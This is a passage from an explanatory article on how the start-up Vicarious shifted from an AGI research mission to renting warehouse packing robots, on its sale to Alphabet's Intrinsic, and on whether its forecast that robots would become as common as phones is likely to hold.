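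So he lost the bet that recent neuroscience would get to general AI first. Whether it can get there more efficiently is still an open question. His co-founder George left Google DeepMind in February 2026 to lead AGI research at Astera, a research institute that has committed more than $1 billion to the effort over ten years, according to McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. That is about four times what Vicarious raised in total. Astera argues that the brain learns continuously from sparse data and runs on roughly 20 watts, and that nobody yet understands how. An Nvidia chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second draws about 700 watts. If the brain needs no more operations than that, it does the same work on a thirty-fifth of the power, and finding out how would be commercially valuable even if AGI already existed.

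## How did the message change when Vicarious turned to robots?

When Phoenix spoke to ZDNet in 2015 or 2016, he had no product to sell and didn't seem to be in a hurry to make one. He said anything Vicarious shipped would be a "side effect" of its research on general AI, a piece it could "slice off and license", and would not drive the research. Introducing the Forbes interview in April 2016, High wrote that Phoenix expected Vicarious to contribute most in the long term, through AGI, and that he called the value it created before then the "exhaust" of the process.

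Robots were already among the likely side effects. Phoenix told ZDNet that making robots, devices and computers smarter was "much more imminent" than general AI, so it made sense to have Samsung and the robot maker ABB as partners.

By November 2017 robots were the main subject. Synced's *Vicarious.ai is Teaching Robots to See The World Like Humans* reported that the company was stepping up work to use RCN, the vision model that read CAPTCHAs, in industrial robots. ABB and Amazon supplied the prototypes. Vicarious now had a head of commercialisation, Xinghua Lou, who said it would provide vision and control modules for warehouse and factory robots. *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty*, an article the company listed on its website, described Vicarious as a "robotics-focused" start-up that had just raised $50 million. The listing dates from February 2020, but the round was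 probably in 2017, since the company's total funding rose from $70 million in early 2015 to more than $130 million by November 2017.

Synced also reported that Vicarious was convinced it could reach AGI by 2040, though Phoenix himself avoided giving a year. The article doesn't quote anyone on the date, which may have come from George or Lou. But the founders were clearly still willing to talk about AGI while they looked for customers in manufacturing. George told Synced that he did not think any other company would reach AGI first.

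Phoenix sounded more cautious on PBS in April 2018. When a presenter asked for the most ambitious thing AGI might do, he qualified his answer with "if one day we're able to invent this thing". He then turned to what was "actually within reach" and said that robotics excited him most. He pointed out that people had put together nearly everything in the room, so progress depends on how many people there are, how fast they work and how well they coordinate. In his earlier cancer example, robot arms were laboratory equipment for a thinking machine, but on PBS he described robots that would speed up progress by themselves.

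He also changed his tone about jobs. High's introduction lists "how AI may replace more jobs than it creates" among the subjects of the 2016 interview. Two years later Phoenix told PBS that AI was "much more incremental" and "much more narrow" than people feared, and that humans would become more important over time. His example was the cash machine, which he said had left the world with more bank tellers than ever. The number of tellers in the United States had risen for decades, but by 2018 it had been falling for about ten years. Phoenix admitted that he didn't know what would happen. He had a reason to be reassuring about jobs, since he hoped to sell robots to employers, but he was also answering a presenter who had asked whether he wanted to take her job.

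### A roadmap with AGI at the end

In March 2020, Vicarious presented itself as a robotics business in a post titled "AI for the Robot Age", where it announced that its first robot lines were running for several companies in North America. Vicarious (2020) wrote that every interesting start-up exists to make a prediction come true, and that its own prediction was that in fifteen years robots would be "as commonplace and easy to use as mobile phones". It mentioned AGI further down the post, in the past tense: "We founded Vicarious to build the first artificial general intelligence."

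The post also used the word "general" in a weaker sense. Vicarious said it had spent a decade building "a general intelligence layer" for robots. This was a software library that let engineers string together commands such as picking an object off a conveyor and inserting it into a fixture. Robots using it could pack dog toys and make-up, assemble circuit boards or tend metalworking machines. They were more general than a welding robot that repeats one movement for years, but far less general than a program that learns everything an adult knows.

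A later version of the company's website has a roadmap that connects the two ambitions. Vicarious set itself beside three famous companies, under the headings of first product, core technology and final goal. SpaceX goes from launching satellites through reusable rockets to a colony on Mars, Amazon from a bookshop to an "everything store", and Microsoft from a BASIC interpreter to a computer on every desk. Vicarious's own row has four steps:

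1. Industrial applications, such as packing boxes, which earn money and expose the software to real objects.
2. AI for robots, the shared library that makes each new application cheaper to build than the last.
3. General-purpose robots, which can be given many different physical jobs without new engineering for each.
4. Human-level AI.

The roadmap has four steps but only three headings, so the last two steps seem to share the place of final goal. The text beside it puts AGI last, calling it "the finish line" on a journey toward more and more capable robots. Customers read about intelligent robots, but engineers thinking of applying see a careers notice further down the same page that reads, "We're on a mission to create Artificial General Intelligence."

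The page is undated, but it lists the company's funding as more than $250 million. The March 2020 post listed more than $150 million, so this version of the page is later. Except for a banner about the sale, the page was presumably written before 2022.

The comparison with SpaceX and Amazon makes the plan look safer than it was. Those companies are famous because their early steps worked, but many others sold a modest first product and never reached a second. The third step is also very large, because a robot that could do any physical job a person can would have to understand instructions, materials and other people, which is already a good part of human-level AI.

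### Money or a body

One explanation for the change is that Vicarious needed revenue, and AGI was hard to sell to factory managers. The founders said in 2011 that their investors were looking fifteen or more years ahead, but by 2020 nine of those years had passed. The other explanation is that robots were part of the plan from the start. In 2011 the founders were already saying that after vision, their system would learn by acting on its surroundings, and ABB invested years before Vicarious had a robot to sell.

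George favoured the second explanation on the Modern CTO Podcast. He said that for the first few years Vicarious was six people doing only research, but they always knew they would build applications and wanted ones that suited the long-term mission. Robotics suited it because any improvement in the algorithms would let robots do more kinds of work. Robots also have bodies and must deal with the physical world, which George considered a core requirement for intelligence. Their first application was picking things out of a cluttered bin and packing them. A five-year-old can do this, but a machine has to recognise the objects, predict how they will move when it pokes them, and turn them the right way round.

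His description of the daily work was more complicated. A warehouse robot has to run around the clock, quickly and with very few failures, so the company did not always use its most sophisticated algorithms there. Some research projects were years from any use and would produce only a paper, and George thought it a mistake to force them into the product. This was sensible management, but it meant that customers were paying for reliability more than for generality, and that a better robot line was not necessarily a step towards AGI.

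Phoenix gave a commercial reason in PYMNTS's *Vicarious*, an interview from the pandemic. He compared buying a robot to buying a computer in 1965, when a customer hired an engineering firm, waited twelve months and got a machine that would do only one thing. He saw a business opportunity in that. His larger hope was that robots would make physical goods as easy to change as software.

Vicarious had probably always planned to work with robots, but it had not planned this particular business. Phoenix had told ZDNet that the company would license pieces of its research to other companies. By 2020 it was designing, installing and servicing whole robot lines, which is much more demanding work for a research company. The need for income explains this change better than the AI's need for a body does, because a laboratory can give its AI a robot arm without promising packing lines to customers.

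### Packing boxes for Pitney Bowes

Vicarious rented out its robots and charged by the number of parts they produced, a model Phoenix called "robots-as-a-service". According to the March 2020 post, the price of an average industrial robot is based on 17.5 years of work at sixteen hours a day, six days a week, or about 87,000 hours, but most manufacturers change their products every year or every season. A company with a Christmas rush could rent a line and send it back afterwards.

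The best-documented customer is Pitney Bowes, the American mailing and logistics company, which used the robots to pack subscription boxes. The work is hard to automate because the contents keep changing. In *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020), a case study, Vicarious reported that its lines handled about 15 new products and 200 combinations of contents every month. They took items from jumbled bins, placed them in boxes moving along the line, and cut the cost per unit by about 35% within a few months. Pitney Bowes paid nothing up front. An executive there said it was remarkable to watch a robotic arm improve with practice.

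These are the seller's figures, and the case study does not give the number of boxes, the original cost or what Vicarious spent to achieve the saving. Vicarious's spending matters because it also kept technical advisers on site, and under a pay-per-piece contract a customer can save money while its supplier loses it. Stacking the finished boxes on pallets was still a work in progress.

Vicarious also named the cosmetics chain Sephora as a customer, and in March 2021 it launched a warehouse system with the robotics company GreyOrange. Multichannel Merchant's *GreyOrange and Vicarious Launch First-of-its-Kind Autonomous Vertical Picking Solution* (2021) describes how GreyOrange's mobile robots bring stock to Vicarious's system for picking. Pitney Bowes was also buying robots from Ambi Robotics. RoboticsTomorrow's *Pitney Bowes and Ambi Robotics Sign $23 Million Deployment Expansion* (2022)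 concerns parcel sorting rather than packing, so it is not evidence that anyone was unhappy with the packing lines. It shows that other young companies were winning sizeable contracts for AI-driven robots.

### The sale to Intrinsic

Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics company, announced in 2022 that it had agreed to buy Vicarious. Phoenix and a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff joined Intrinsic, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind. The companies did not disclose the price, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*, so it is unclear whether the investors got their money back.

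George had argued that robotics and AGI research belonged together, but Alphabet separated them as soon as it bought Vicarious. That may only be because it already had one company for industrial robots and another for AGI.

Phoenix became chief product and revenue officer. "Humanity is entering a golden age for intelligent robotics," he said in Intrinsic's announcement, and he called the merger a huge leap forward for "our shared mission". The notes to The Quest Pod's *Scott Phoenix*, from his time at Vicarious, give the company two aims, creating AGI and bringing about "a new golden age of robotics". At Intrinsic, only the robotics aim remained. The shared mission was to make industrial robots usable by millions more businesses, and the combined team began building a software platform for the people who program them. This was closer to the licensing Phoenix had once described to ZDNet than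 to running packing lines.

In early 2023, Intrinsic was laying off 40 people, nearly a fifth of its staff, Victor reported in *Alphabet Job Cuts Widen to Robotics Subsidiary*. Phoenix left at about that time. In November 2025, Intrinsic formed a joint venture with Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones, to put AI-driven robots into Foxconn's American factories, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and Nvidia supplier Foxconn will join forces*.

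On 25 February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Intrinsic stopped being a separate Alphabet company and became a distinct group within Google. Intrinsic said it would use Google's Gemini models and work closely with Google DeepMind. George left DeepMind that same month, so the two parts of Vicarious narrowly missed being reunited.

The move also reverses the order Vicarious expected to follow, from industrial robots to general-purpose ones and then to human-level AI. Google first built broadly capable neural networks, trained mostly on text and pictures, and is now adapting them to industrial robots.

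### As common as mobile phones?

The March 2020 post's forecast about robots and phones has a deadline of March 2035. The roadmap page repeats "in fifteen years" without a date, so its deadline could be a year or two later. Phoenix had made a stronger claim on PBS, that robots would be "more common than cell phones", but he gave no year, so that forecast can never be proved wrong.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024. About 5.8 billion people had a mobile phone subscription at the end of that year, according to the GSMA, which represents network operators. That is roughly one industrial robot for every 1,200 phone users. The number of robots would have to double every year to match the number of phone users by March 2035. It grew by 9% in 2024, and at that rate there would be about 11 million robots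 by then.

Mobile phones spread about as fast as anything has, from some 11 million subscriptions worldwide in 1990 to 2.2 billion fifteen years later. That was a two-hundredfold increase, whereas industrial robots would need to multiply more than a thousandfold in ten years.

The forecast looks better if household machines count. People bought about 20 million consumer robots in 2024, many of them vacuum cleaners, against about 1.2 billion smartphones. That sixtyfold gap could be closed, since mobile subscriptions grew by about that much in the 1990s. But Vicarious had more in mind than a vacuum cleaner that does one job. Humanoid robots come closer, and the research firm Omdia estimated that only about 13,000 of them shipped in 2025.

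Vicarious also predicted that robots would be as easy to use as phones, and the gap between that prediction and the outcome is harder to measure. In its 2026 announcement, Intrinsic compared its platform to Android, Google's operating system for phones. It promised that developers could build robot applications without "hundreds of programming hours", whereas using a phone requires no programming.
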